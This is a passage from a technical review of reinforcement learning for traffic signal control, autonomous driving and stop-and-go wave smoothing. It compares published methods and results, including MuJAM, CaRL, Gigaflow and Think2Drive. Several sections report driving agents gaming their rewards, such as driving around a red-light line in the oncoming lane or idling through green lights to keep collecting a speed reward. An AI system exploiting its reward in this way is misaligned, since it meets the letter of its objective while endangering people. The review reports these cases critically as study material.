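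This is good evidence that an agent trained on a single demand pattern can fail on others. It is weaker evidence against model-free learning in general, because an engineer could train the DQN agent on many patterns, and the inventors don't report testing that. They also trained the model and tested the controller in SUMO, so the tests varied demand but not driver behavior.

The planner also has to estimate traffic it can't observe, for example from recent demand. A car moving at 14 metres per second crosses the 200-metre detection zone in about 14 seconds, but a rollout through the other four phases lasts at least 40 seconds. Many of the cars that would arrive during the rollout are not yet in view when it starts.

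A learned model may not be necessary for these benefits. *A Case for Monte Carlo Tree Search in Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Smirnov, Sanner and Abdulhai, 2023) pairs tree search with a simple hand-built model of queues and platoons. This controller produced less delay than DQN at a single intersection and was easier to transfer to other layouts and sets of phases. Much of the advantage may therefore come from planning itself. Both groups add that an engineer can inspect the predicted traffic to see why the controller chose a phase, which is much harder with a model-free network.

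### MuJAM: planning for many intersections

With several intersections, the planner has to choose a joint action, or one phase for each intersection. Twenty intersections with two options each have 2²⁰ joint actions, so checking every one would take more than a million model predictions per step. *Model-based graph reinforcement learning for inductive traffic signal control* (Devailly, Larocque and Charlin, 2022) introduces MuJAM, which is designed to avoid this. MuJAM builds on MuZero, a game-playing method whose latent model only has to predict rewards, returns and which actions the search will favour. It does not have to reconstruct observations, as DreamerV3's model does.

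MuJAM represents the road network as a graph of vehicles, lanes, phases and the connections between lanes. It evaluates a joint action as follows:

1. A graph neural network combines the positions and speeds of the vehicles in each lane. It then passes information between connected lanes three times, so that each lane has a list of numbers describing the traffic and signals around it.
2. The program updates the signals with fixed rules. It records which connections the joint action opens, which are yellow and how long ago each signal changed. The network doesn't have to learn any of this.
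3. The network passes information between lanes three more times, now with the updated signals. This learned step stands in for the response of the traffic over the next second.
4. Two small networks estimate the immediate reward and the later return for each lane. The sum over all lanes is the score of the joint action.

Another small network, called the prior, gives each phase at each intersection a probability. The program uses these probabilities to draw one phase per intersection, which makes one candidate joint action to score, and repeats the draw to get more candidates. The prior then trains on the phases in the best candidate, so later draws contain more good combinations. Six intersections with two options each have 64 joint actions, and MuJAM's rule for adding candidates allows about 25 of them in a search of 50 trajectories.

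In the tests, each of those trajectories was a single one-second step. A phase change takes several seconds to get any cars moving, so practically all of its benefit comes after the simulated step and is included only in the estimate of later return. MuJAM compares joint actions before choosing one, but unlike MPC, it does not simulate how the queues would develop over the next minute.

### Zero-shot tests and Manhattan

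Devailly and colleagues trained MuJAM on small random road networks, mostly with two to six intersections, then tested it on new networks and traffic without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. They mainly compared it with IG-RL, an earlier model-free controller that Devailly (2022) also presents in *Three Essays on Inductive Graph Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Traffic Signal Control*. IG-RL also uses a graph network, so it can run on new road layouts, but it can only keep the current phase or move to the next one in a fixed order. MuJAM can follow a fixed order or choose any phase.

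Vehicles had less delay under MuJAM than under IG-RL, fixed-time control or a rule that changes phase when stopped cars outnumber moving ones. MuJAM did best when it could choose any phase, but it also beat IG-RL when it had to follow a fixed phase order, so the freedom to choose doesn't explain the whole advantage. A version that searched separately at each intersection did worse than one that scored joint actions, which suggests that coordination helped.

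MuJAM also learned from less data, partly because it kept redoing its search on recorded traffic during training, using its latest weights. Without this step, it lagged behind IG-RL for the first 10,000 training steps.

Devailly and colleagues ran a larger test on the road network of Manhattan, with 3,971 signal controllers and 55,641 lanes. Fixed-time control ran for the first 30 minutes, while about 18,000 vehicles entered the network, and each method then controlled the signals for an hour. MuJAM had the lowest total delay. IG-RL started well but fell behind the simple rule, perhaps because the traffic became much denser than anything in its training.

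However, MuJAM did no search in Manhattan. Devailly and colleagues set the search budget to zero to keep the computation manageable, so the prior network chose the phases alone. The test therefore provides no evidence that looking ahead when choosing a phase reduced delay. Planning may have helped indirectly, because the prior had learned from search results during training. But MuJAM and IG-RL also represent phases differently and train in different ways, so the gap between them can't be attributed to planning. Comparing the same trained network with and without search, on a small part of Manhattan, would have been more informative.

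The demand was also synthetic. The streets came from OpenStreetMap, but the trips were random rather than based on traffic observed in Manhattan. The test is strong evidence that a policy trained on a few intersections can control thousands in a simulator, but it can't be used to estimate how much MuJAM would reduce delays on the actual streets.

### Giving forecasts to a model-free learner

A model can also forecast traffic for a model-free agent, which then chooses the action. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this in *FutureLight*, which uses the planned routes and departure times that drivers enter into navigation systems. In their example, two cars are waiting north–south and one is waiting east–west, so a controller that uses only current queues would give north–south the green light. If four more cars are due on the east–west road within 30 seconds, east–west is the better choice.

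FutureLight runs vehicles' planned routes through a fast simulator that tracks the order of vehicles in each lane and the delay at each signal. The simulator is hand-designed, but a learned component estimates how long a vehicle takes to travel along a lane. A DQN agent uses the simulator's forecast in its state, reward and training target. The target combines simulated rewards for the near future with the network's estimate of later rewards.

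Each signal change makes the previous forecast out of date, and one round of training calls the simulator 120 times. Xu and colleagues saved time by resuming from the part of the simulation that the change did not affect and stopping once they had the forecast they needed. On their New York network, this cut re-simulation time from 48 minutes to 0.6 minutes. They also replaced the usual vehicle-by-vehicle simulator with the fast one during training, and report that overall training became more than 30 times faster.

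Xu and colleagues found that the forecasts consistently improved signal control. Wiering and colleagues had found no such benefit from drivers' destinations, but their controller used destinations to estimate a car's remaining wait, whereas FutureLight uses routes to predict when cars will arrive. But if the same simulator produces both the forecasts and the training traffic, the forecasts are more accurate than they would be on a street, and the agent may learn to rely on them too heavily. Many drivers also don't share their routes.

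### Combining predictive control with learning

A learner can also correct the decisions of a predictive controller. Remmerswaal, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested this at two simulated intersections in *Combined MPC and reinforcement learning for traffic signal control*. Once per 60-second cycle, MPC chooses the green times that minimise the total time vehicles would spend in the network over the next three cycles. A DQN agent then adjusts the green at each intersection by one of nine amounts between −10 and +10. The true demand differed from the demand that MPC expected. The table gives the total time spent in the network, in vehicle-hours, for one steady demand pattern (A) and two varying ones:

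| Controller | Demand A | Demand B | Demand C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 137.6 | 141.3 | 157.0 |
| MPC alone | 125.2 | 123.2 | 145.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 122.5 | 121.6 | 138.2 |
| MPC with learned corrections | 117.1 | 118.1 | 140.3 |

The corrections reduced the total by 3.3–6.5% compared with MPC alone. Reinforcement learning alone did best on demand C, but it could act every second and vary the cycle length, so the comparison is not quite fair to the other controllers.

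The combination had a larger advantage during training. It performed well from the first one-hour episode because MPC already provided reasonable green times, while the agent without MPC performed badly until about the 160th. On a street, the combination would spare drivers most of those 160 hours of poor control. However, the reward penalises any difference between the actual number of vehicles and the number MPC predicted, so the agent loses reward even when it clears the traffic faster than predicted.

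In *SelectLight*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2026) give the learner a narrower role. Every 5 seconds, a predictive controller at each intersection prepares up to 25 plans for the next two minutes. No plan is worse than another on all three of delay, longest queue and number of stops. A policy trained with PPO picks one plan and can't alter it. Every plan respects the limits on green times and phase order, so the policy can't break them. An engineer can also check the predicted results of the plan it picked.

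Luo and colleagues tested SelectLight on two simulated networks of 28 intersections each, modelled on areas of Lianyungang and Shanghai. Its advantage grew with demand. At twice the normal demand in Lianyungang, queueing delay was a modest 5.57% lower than under the best of six other controllers, which included MPC with a fixed rule for choosing between plans.

### Computing time, joint actions and changed routes

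Decision-time planning has to finish before the next decision is due. A controller that compares two actions with ten 60-second rollouts each simulates 1,200 seconds of traffic per decision. If it decides once a second, its model has to run at least 1,200 times as fast as real traffic. Parallel computing helps because the rollouts don't depend on one another. A more selective search also helps. The algorithm in *Monte Carlo Tree Search-Based Mixed Traffic Flow Control Algorithm for Arterial Intersections* (Cheng, 2020) ran eight times as fast as a basic tree search. Computing time need not be a serious obstacle at a single intersection. SelectLight generated its plans within 5.4 milliseconds in 99% of cases, about a thousandth of the time available.

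Planning for a network is harder because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of intersections. Remmerswaal and colleagues' agent has 9² = 81 possible corrections for two intersections, but would have nearly 3.5 billion for ten. In Manhattan, even with two options per signal, the number of joint actions would have 1,196 digits. MuJAM samples a few joint actions, while SelectLight plans each intersection separately and takes its neighbours' previous plans as given. Both methods can miss the best combination. On a simulated freeway, Onur and colleagues instead use MPC to set the controls that change slowly and a trained agent to set those that need frequent updates.

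A planner's predictions can be wrong when drivers change their routes, and faster computers do not fix this. Suppose a planner predicts that 12 cars will arrive from the upstream signal and reserves 24 seconds of green for them, but a navigation app sends half of them down another street. Up to 12 seconds of that green are then wasted, and the other street receives six cars missing from its signal's forecast. Better signal timing can itself cause drivers to change routes, since shorter delays on a road attract more of them.

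Frequent replanning limits the damage from wrong predictions but doesn't prevent it. SelectLight predicts arrivals from typical travel times and turning shares, then corrects the predictions using cameras that identify vehicles. If predicted cars don't appear, the program removes them from the queue or assigns them to other lanes. It can do this only after the cars should have arrived, because the cameras cover only about the last 20 metres of each lane. Luo and colleagues kept the traffic on each route fixed in their simulations, so their results don't include this problem. An engineer can measure its effect by letting simulated drivers change routes in response to delays, without giving the planner the new routes in advance.

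## Training a vehicle to drive

When drivers change their routes, a signal controller's predictions go wrong over several minutes. An agent that drives a car must respond to people who react to it within a second, and a wrong prediction can cause a crash rather than wasted green time.

### How driving differs from signal control

A signal agent typically decides every 5 or 10 seconds, while many driving agents decide ten times a second. The same discount factor therefore makes a driving agent far more short-sighted. At γ = 0.99, a reward 69 decisions away counts half as much as an immediate one. Those 69 decisions take 11.5 minutes for a signal that decides every 10 seconds and about 7 seconds for a car that decides ten times a second.

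The actions are also continuous, since a steering wheel can take any angle, whereas a signal has only a handful of phases. Many designers simplify the task by dividing the range of angles into steps, or by letting the agent set only the speed along a fixed path.

Driving failures are rare and severe. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, cite an average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km driven in the United States. At 50 km/h and ten decisions a second, a driver would make about 600 million decisions per crash. A signal agent can learn from every queue, but a driving agent as safe as the average American driver would rarely experience the crashes it most needs to learn to avoid.

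Other road users also react to the agent. Most cars stop at a red light whatever their drivers intend, but a merging agent has to predict whether the driver behind will make room, and its own movements affect that driver's decision.

A car also has to recognise its surroundings before it can respond to them. Much of the research avoids this problem by giving the agent exact positions and speeds from the simulator. Researchers call these privileged inputs, because a real car has to estimate them from its sensors.

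### Why imitation usually comes first

Most systems that drive directly from sensor data learn by imitating an expert driver, as Yang, Jia and colleagues note in *Raw2Drive* (2025). The simplest form is behaviour cloning, which treats driving as ordinary prediction. Given N recorded pairs of a state sᵢ and the expert's action aᵢ, it looks for the policy π that minimises

(1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

where ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's. This needs no reward function and no trial and error. The policy also picks up habits that are hard to write into a reward, such as how much room to leave a cyclist.

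Cloning is limited because the recordings cover only the situations the expert got into. If a cloned policy drifts half a metre towards the kerb, where careful drivers seldom go, it has few examples of how to recover and may drift further. It can also learn the wrong cause of an action. For example, it could learn to brake when the dashboard brake light is on, since the two always occur together in the recordings.

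Reinforcement learning lets the agent experience the results of its own mistakes. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, compared both approaches on nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded driving. In one version of the test, the other cars replay their recorded movements. In the other, they follow simple rules and respond to the car ahead. Scores run from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Type | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
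|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.6 | 76.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |

The two planners trained by imitation lost 7 to 9 points when the other cars began to react to them, while CaRL lost less than one. Even a replay of the original human drive fell from 93.5 to 80.3, because a recording cannot respond when the cars around it behave differently. Reinforcement learning therefore fixed a weakness of imitation here, but the hand-written rules still scored higher than every learned planner in the table.

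### From a real car to self-play

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall et al., 2018) trained a real car rather than a simulated one, in a small number of episodes, with a safety driver ready to take over. Jaeger and colleagues place it among the early work that used simple rewards, such as a reward for forward speed in episodes that end at the first infraction. Such rewards worked only where no other road users were present. Training a real car among other road users would endanger them, and a safety driver who intervenes in time prevents the agent from learning what would have happened.

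Self-play avoids the danger by filling a simulator with copies of the agent. According to *TerraZero* (2026), this helps because the traffic improves along with the policy, so the interactions get harder without anyone designing them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple took self-play further than anyone before them with a simulator called Gigaflow. It runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and one small network controls them all. Every 0.3 seconds of simulated time, each agent picks one of 12 actions, which combine four changes in forward acceleration with three in sideways acceleration.

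The network trains with PPO. Its reward includes terms for progress to a goal, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position and red lights. Each agent draws its own weights for these terms and receives them as input, but not the other agents' weights. It therefore has to cope with cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the traffic. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

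Most moments on the road are uneventful, and the critic predicts their outcome well, so the advantage is close to zero and the agent learns little from them. Gigaflow discards these transitions, about 80% of the total, which more than doubles training speed. It also limits red lights to 10 seconds during training. If γ is 0.99, a reward on the far side of the intersection keeps 72% of its value after a 10-second wait but only 13% after a minute, so an agent can earn a higher return by running a long red light, even with a penalty. Agents trained on short lights still waited at longer ones in later tests.

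A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight GPUs. It costs under $8,000, based on the reported cost of less than $5 per million km. Without further training, the policy beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed. On Waymax, which uses recordings from Waymo's vehicles, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. The others mostly involved simulated cars that swerved into the policy's car, or scenarios that began with a collision already under way.

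The best-known result is an average of more than 3 million km between incidents, over three times the human figure of 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The two figures are hardly comparable, because every other vehicle in the test ran the same policy. The researchers also set all the vehicles to put safety first, reduced the random disturbances, and let the agents act more often than in training. The result is good evidence that copies of one cautious policy can share a road for a very long time with few incidents, but much weaker evidence about how that policy would perform among human drivers.

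### What self-play does not teach

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu, where they eventually want to use it on a real car. They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, on a detailed map of the city. One trained on 630 years of driving and the other, a slower Transformer, on 57 years.

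Both policies did far worse than Gigaflow in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction. They scored 17 to 30 on three sets of routes where Gigaflow scored 92 to 99. Smaller networks and less training are likely reasons, and unlike Gigaflow, these policies had never trained on CARLA's maps. The Transformer still collided with other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow on those routes.

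Many of the failures came from the reward. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the intersection and penalized the vehicle for crossing it. The Transformer sometimes avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the others occurred because CARLA defines a violation differently from the training simulator. Gigaflow seems to have modelled red lights in much the same way but committed very few violations, and nobody has explained the difference.

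Priority at intersections is a harder problem. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and a car that should give way, none collided, but the car on the main road yielded 59% of the time. When the researchers hid the line that marks who must give way, behaviour changed in only one case. The agents had learned to negotiate using speed and position, with no detectable use of traffic law. This works among copies of one policy because both cars follow the same unwritten convention, but a human driver on the main road would expect to go first.

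The policy handled pedestrians no better. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk, and when a pedestrian was already crossing, it drove across in front of them 15% of the time. The reward penalised collisions but included nothing about giving way, and the simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths, so they couldn't respond to the car.

Sisask and colleagues suggest further penalties, but say they have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded. Human data may be easier to obtain than such a formula. *SPACeR* (2025) describes two ways to use it. Human-regularised PPO penalises the agent for departing from a policy cloned from a small set of human drives, while *SPACeR*'s own method uses a large model of human driving to reward agents for behaving as people would. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch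 of human data*, also add a small amount of recorded driving to self-play. *TerraZero* argues that a penalty of this kind ties the agent to situations in the recordings and limits what it can discover. This matters in rare emergencies, where the recordings have the fewest examples, but it matters less at an ordinary intersection, where the agent needs to behave as other drivers expect.

Other work from 2026 makes the simulated world more realistic. In Gigaflow, pedestrians move according to the same equations as cars, with different dimensions and settings. *SHRED* (2026) trains vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians together but gives each type its own way of moving, goals and reward. *Pictura* (2026) replaces the list of nearby objects with a simple rendered view from each vehicle and trains on these views with PPO. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also uses rendered views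 but trains on them with a form of DAgger, because reinforcement learning would need billions of steps of experience. In DAgger, a teacher supplies the correct action for the states that the learner reaches.

PlusAI (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, says it trains its automated trucks with self-play because the most dangerous encounters are so rare that a person can drive for years without meeting a particular one. This is a sensible reason, but a company's account of its training is not evidence of how safely its trucks drive.

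### CaRL and the simple reward

Model-free learning can also work at scale without self-play. Jaeger and colleagues used PPO to train a single car in CARLA, among traffic controlled by the simulator's own rules. They argue that the usual driving rewards had limited PPO's performance.

Earlier agents such as Roach, the most popular model-free planner for CARLA, received a reward at every step for matching a desired speed, position and direction calculated by hand-written rules. Such a reward makes learning easier at first but creates loopholes. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car keeps collecting the speed reward. When Jaeger and colleagues trained Roach agents, some learned to wait through a short green light to collect this reward again during the next red.

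CaRL's reward at each step is

r = RC × Πp − T

where RC is the percentage of the route completed in that step. The factors p fall below 1 when the agent breaks a minor rule such as the speed limit. A collision or a red-light violation ends the episode and costs T = 1 point. The whole route is worth only 100 points, so the agent can't earn more by waiting.

This reward gives the agent less guidance. With a standard batch of 256 samples per update, CaRL's reward produced a driving score of 21 and Roach's produced 34. With 1,024 samples, CaRL's produced 38 and Roach's produced 2. The agent trained with Roach's reward had got stuck in a policy of hardly driving, which still earned rewards for position and direction. Large batches matter because they let many simulators run in parallel, which allowed Jaeger and colleagues to train on 300 million samples in a week on eight GPUs. If each sample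 covers a tenth of a second, that is nearly a year of driving, or about 137,000 km at the trained agent's average speed.

The final CaRL agent scored 64 on a CARLA benchmark with several staged emergencies per route, compared with 22 for Roach and 62 for PlanT, the best imitation-learning planner. It hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, scored 73 and hit half as many vehicles as CaRL, but it receives advance information about which emergency is coming. CaRL's remaining failures include missed motorway exits and rear-end collisions when another car runs a red light.

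CaRL also needs far less experience than Gigaflow. With a billion samples, it scored 93.1 on nuPlan's reactive test, close to Gigaflow's 93.8 after a trillion. Gigaflow needs more samples partly because it learns a range of driving styles, while CaRL learns one. Gigaflow's score was also harder to achieve, because CaRL trained in the nuPlan simulator and Gigaflow did not.

### Think2Drive: practising inside a learned model

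The CARLA simulator is slow to train in because loading a route and its emergencies can take 40 seconds or more, and a model-free agent needs a great many routes. A learned world model can replace the simulator for most of the training.

Early driving world models were used for imitation as well as reinforcement learning. MILE (2022) used model-based imitation, learning a model and a policy only from recorded drives. *Think2Drive* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2024) used a world model for reinforcement learning. Its model takes privileged inputs and, like DreamerV3, predicts latent states and rewards. The planner trains in 15-step rollouts that start from recorded moments, and a critic estimates the return after the last step.

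An agent that practises many kinds of emergency can get stuck on a policy that suits only the easiest ones. Keeping well back is the right response to a car that brakes suddenly, but it prevents the agent from merging into fast traffic. Li and colleagues therefore reset the planner to random weights halfway through training, but keep the world model. Because that model already predicts traffic well, the new planner recovers quickly. A model-free agent reset in the same way would have to relearn from the slow simulator.

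Think2Drive trained in three days on one GPU. On a benchmark that Li and colleagues built from CARLA's emergencies, it scored 83.8, compared with 57.5 for Roach, and had about a seventh as many collisions with vehicles. Jaeger and colleagues later rebuilt both systems from their publications and got the opposite ranking:

| Benchmark | Roach (model-free) | Think2Drive (model-based) | CaRL (model-free) |
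|---|---|---|---|
| CornerCaseRepo, run by Li and colleagues | 57.5 | 83.8 | not tested |
| Longest6 v2, run by Jaeger and colleagues | 22 | 7 | 64 |

Neither comparison is conclusive. Each group's own method did best on the benchmark that group chose. Think2Drive's code is not public, so the rebuilt version may lack a detail the original depended on. Roach's public training code does not work with CARLA's staged emergencies. If Li and colleagues used a version of Roach that had never trained on them, its low score is weak evidence about model-free learning.

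Jaeger and colleagues also doubt the score of 56.8 that Li and colleagues reported for the "official" CARLA test routes. Those routes contain roughly 90 emergencies each, and Think2Drive handled 84% of emergencies when tested on them one at a time. If a typical failure multiplies the driving score by 0.65, each emergency multiplies it by 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.65 = 0.944 on average. After 90 emergencies, the expected score is 100 × 0.944⁹⁰, or about 0.6. This assumes that failures are independent, but no plausible correction would raise 0.6 to 56.8, so the reported score probably comes from shorter or modified routes.

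### Raw2Drive: from privileged inputs to cameras

Think2Drive cannot control a real car directly, because no sensor supplies the inputs it needs. Li and colleagues used it to teach a policy that drives from sensor data, but that policy scored only 36.4, compared with 83.8 for Think2Drive. Reinforcement learning directly from camera images has also performed poorly. According to Yang and colleagues, an earlier model-free attempt took about 50 million steps and 57 days to train, yet performed far worse than imitation learning.

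Raw2Drive trains two world models. The first resembles Think2Drive's and learns from a privileged map-like view from above. The second receives video from several cameras and readings from a motion sensor. It learns to reconstruct the view from above and to reproduce the first model's internal states, for the current moment and throughout each rollout. It doesn't predict future video, most of which is irrelevant to driving.

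Small random differences could make the two rollouts diverge. If the first model predicts that the car ahead brakes and the second predicts that it continues, the second would learn from a future that doesn't match its own prediction. Yang and colleagues therefore sample each random outcome once, from the camera model, and feed it to both models.

The camera policy then trains in these paired rollouts, with rewards supplied by the privileged model. The camera model failed to learn stable reward predictions because two consecutive video frames can look almost identical even when only one carries a large penalty. After training, the car needs only the camera model and its policy.

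Training Raw2Drive took 64 GPU-days, compared with about 30 for the imitation system UniAD. Yang and colleagues report that Raw2Drive beat imitation methods by a large margin on CARLA's harder benchmark and on a related one, Bench2Drive. No model-free system that drives from raw sensors had a result on the harder benchmark, so it's unclear from this test how much of the gain came from the world models and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

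Carmakers are interested in the same combination. In *WorldRFT*, Yang, Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at the carmaker Li Auto, first train a latent world model without labelled images and then improve its planner with reinforcement learning. They are concerned that a model trained to reconstruct a scene mixes up what matters for planning with what matters only for perception.

### Predicting each vehicle separately

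DreamerV3's latent state mixes information about different vehicles. *Dream to Drive with Predictive Individual World Model* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each vehicle its own latent state. Its model, PIWM, covers the agent's car and the ten nearest vehicles, and uses an attention mechanism to represent how they affect one another. PIWM learns to predict where the agent's car and its five nearest neighbours will be over the next two seconds, instead of reconstructing the current scene. Predicting these positions well requires inferring what the other drivers intend.

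The policy trains on 15-step rollouts, which last 1.5 seconds. Its task is easier than those of the other agents in this section because the car follows the recorded driver's path and the policy only picks a target speed of 0, 3, 6 or 9 metres per second.

Gao and colleagues tested it on recorded traffic at US intersections without signals. Each method trained for 500,000 steps, or about 14 hours of driving. The table shows the percentage of trips completed without a collision, first in eight difficult scenarios the agents had practised and then in 156 new ones. SAC is a model-free method that reuses old transitions, as DQN does.

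| Method | Practised scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Random speeds | 0 | 42 |
| PPO | 0 | 33 |
| DQN | 29 | 43 |
| SAC | 9 | 46 |
| DreamerV3 | 40 | 56 |
| PIWM | 85 | 75 |

With equal data, both model-based methods beat all three model-free ones. Adding only separate states to DreamerV3 raised its results to just 50% and 61%, so most of PIWM's further gain came from predicting paths and interactions. Success fell when the model predicted less than two seconds ahead, which is too short to reveal a driver's intentions, and when it predicted more than three seconds ahead, because the predictions became unreliable.

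The random driver completed 42% of the new scenarios, so many of them require no skill, which makes the second column a less reliable measure of driving ability. PPO did worse than the random driver, but it trained for only 500,000 steps. CaRL used the same algorithm with 600 times as many, so this experiment shows only what PPO can do with very little data.

PIWM still collided in 24% of the new scenarios. The test setup may have caused some of these crashes, because the other cars replay their recorded movements and will drive into a car that waits where the original driver did not. The reward also discourages waiting. The agent loses 3 points for each second it stands still and 60 points for hitting a car at full speed, so a 20-second wait carries the same penalty as a full-speed crash.

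### Data, computation and rare situations

In the driving results, as in signal control, a learned model saves the most data when data are scarce. PIWM learned a useful policy from 14 hours of simulated driving. Gigaflow's agents, which had a much harder task, needed 90 million km before they could reliably merge out of a blocked lane.

Savings in computation are less certain. Think2Drive used 3 GPU-days, CaRL 56 and Gigaflow just under 80, although the GPUs were of different types. But the argument for Think2Drive's learned model depends on CARLA being slow, and engineers can also speed CARLA up directly. Jaeger and colleagues report that better software, settings and parallel training raised their throughput about a hundredfold. They argue that the benefits of a learned model then don't justify the errors it introduces. Gigaflow already runs 360,000 times faster than real time, so a learned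 model would save little time.

That calculation may be different for training from cameras, because rendering realistic images is slow and no one has shown Gigaflow's speed with them. At 1,000 images a second, collecting the billion samples used for CaRL's best nuPlan result would take about 12 days, and collecting Gigaflow's trillion would take over 30 years. An engineer who needs to train from cameras therefore has more reason to use a learned model or a method that needs less experience.

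Both approaches depend on designers making rare situations common during training. Gigaflow adds inattentive drivers and discards uneventful moments. Li and colleagues generate short routes full of emergencies and draw half of the world model's training samples from the moments just before an episode ends. A model-free agent practises on the simulator's own version of each emergency, while a model-based agent practises on the world model's version, which is least reliable for rare events.

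Short rollouts limit such errors, but they cannot cover a whole emergency. A car braking from 50 km/h at 4 metres per second squared takes about 3.5 seconds to stop, more than twice the length of PIWM's rollouts. If a child steps into the road, the rollout can end while the car is still moving, and the critic has to estimate whether it will stop in time. An engineer should therefore test the critic on recorded emergencies as well as the model's predictions, and run the finished policy through complete emergencies in the original simulator.

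## Training some vehicles to smooth the traffic around them

A flow-controlling agent is rewarded for improving the traffic around it, unlike the driving agents in the previous section. Much of the research on flow-controlling agents aims to remove stop-and-go waves, a kind of traffic jam.

### How a small braking error becomes a wave

When a driver in dense traffic slows slightly, the driver behind reacts late and must brake a little harder. The next driver brakes harder still, until someone many cars back stops completely. Cars then leave the front of the jam while others join the rear, so the jam moves backwards along the road. This can happen without an accident, a merge or a lane change.

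The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a widely used hand-built model of car-following, reproduces this growth. It sets a car's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + v × Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its preferred speed, s the gap to the car ahead, s* the desired gap and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. s₀ is the minimum gap, T the preferred time gap, a the maximum acceleration and b the comfortable braking rate. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) uses a preferred speed of 35 m/s, a time gap of 1.24 seconds, a minimum gap of 2 metres, a maximum acceleration of 1.3 m/s² and a comfortable braking rate of 2 m/s². With these values, in traffic moving at 10 m/s, a speed oscillation that repeats every 40 seconds grows by about 1% from each car to the next, so a dip of 1 m/s grows to nearly 7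 m/s after 200 cars.

One car can interrupt this growth by keeping a steadier speed than the car ahead. Suppose the car ahead alternates between 20 seconds at 15 m/s and 20 seconds at 5 m/s. A follower at a constant 10 m/s covers the same distance in the same time, and everyone behind it has a steady car to follow. However, the gap in front of the follower grows by 100 metres during each fast period, then closes during the slow one. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, note that the required gap can reach 320 metres. They also note that in earlier field experiments, other drivers moved into large gaps or tailgated the car that left them.

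### The ring-road experiment

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested the idea with 21 or 22 real cars on a circular track 260 metres around. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead and close any gap that opened. Waves appeared within one to three minutes. One car then switched to driving more smoothly, while the others continued as before.

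The researchers designed all the controllers by hand. FollowerStopper drives at a target speed that an outside observer chooses, and slows down only when the gap becomes too small. In a second experiment, a trained person tried to do the same using the speedometer. A third controller, a proportional-integral (PI) controller, set its own target from the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds. The table compares the period when waves first appeared with the best period under control:

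| Controller | Spread of speeds (m/s) | Fuel (litres/100 km) | Hard braking (per car per km) | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| Trained person | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| PI controller | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

FollowerStopper worked best with a target speed of 7.5 m/s, the average speed of the traffic. When the observer raised the target to 8 m/s, the controlled car caught up with the car ahead and had to brake, and the wave returned.

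The experiment is strong evidence that one car in about twenty can damp a traffic wave when other drivers cannot overtake that car. It is weak evidence about savings on a highway, because each row comes from one run of seven to ten minutes and drivers were told to close gaps, which kept them from smoothing the traffic themselves. Ji and colleagues add that the ring had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as real highways.

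### Learning the controller in Flow

FollowerStopper works well only if someone gives it the right target speed. *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) instead used model-free reinforcement learning to find controllers in simulation. Flow is a software framework that connects a traffic simulator such as SUMO to standard learning algorithms. An engineer chooses the road layout, the share of cars to control, what those cars observe and how they are rewarded. On a single-lane road, a small neural network with only partial observations learned to eliminate stop-and-go waves.

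Jang and colleagues describe a later test on a simulated section of Interstate 210 in California, where a 5 m/s speed limit at the far end created waves. The agents controlled 10% of the cars. Each one observed its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and its reward penalised energy use. Average fuel consumption across all vehicles fell by 25% without reducing throughput. When the researchers changed the speed limit, the same policy did about as well as a FollowerStopper given the new limit as its target, even though the policy had to infer the right speed from the car ahead. The PI controller on the ring also chose its own target, so learning isn't the only way to avoid relying on an outside observer.

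### Training for Interstate 24

In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of universities and industry partners tested 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. People steered while software controlled the speed. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 97 of the cars used a controller trained with PPO.

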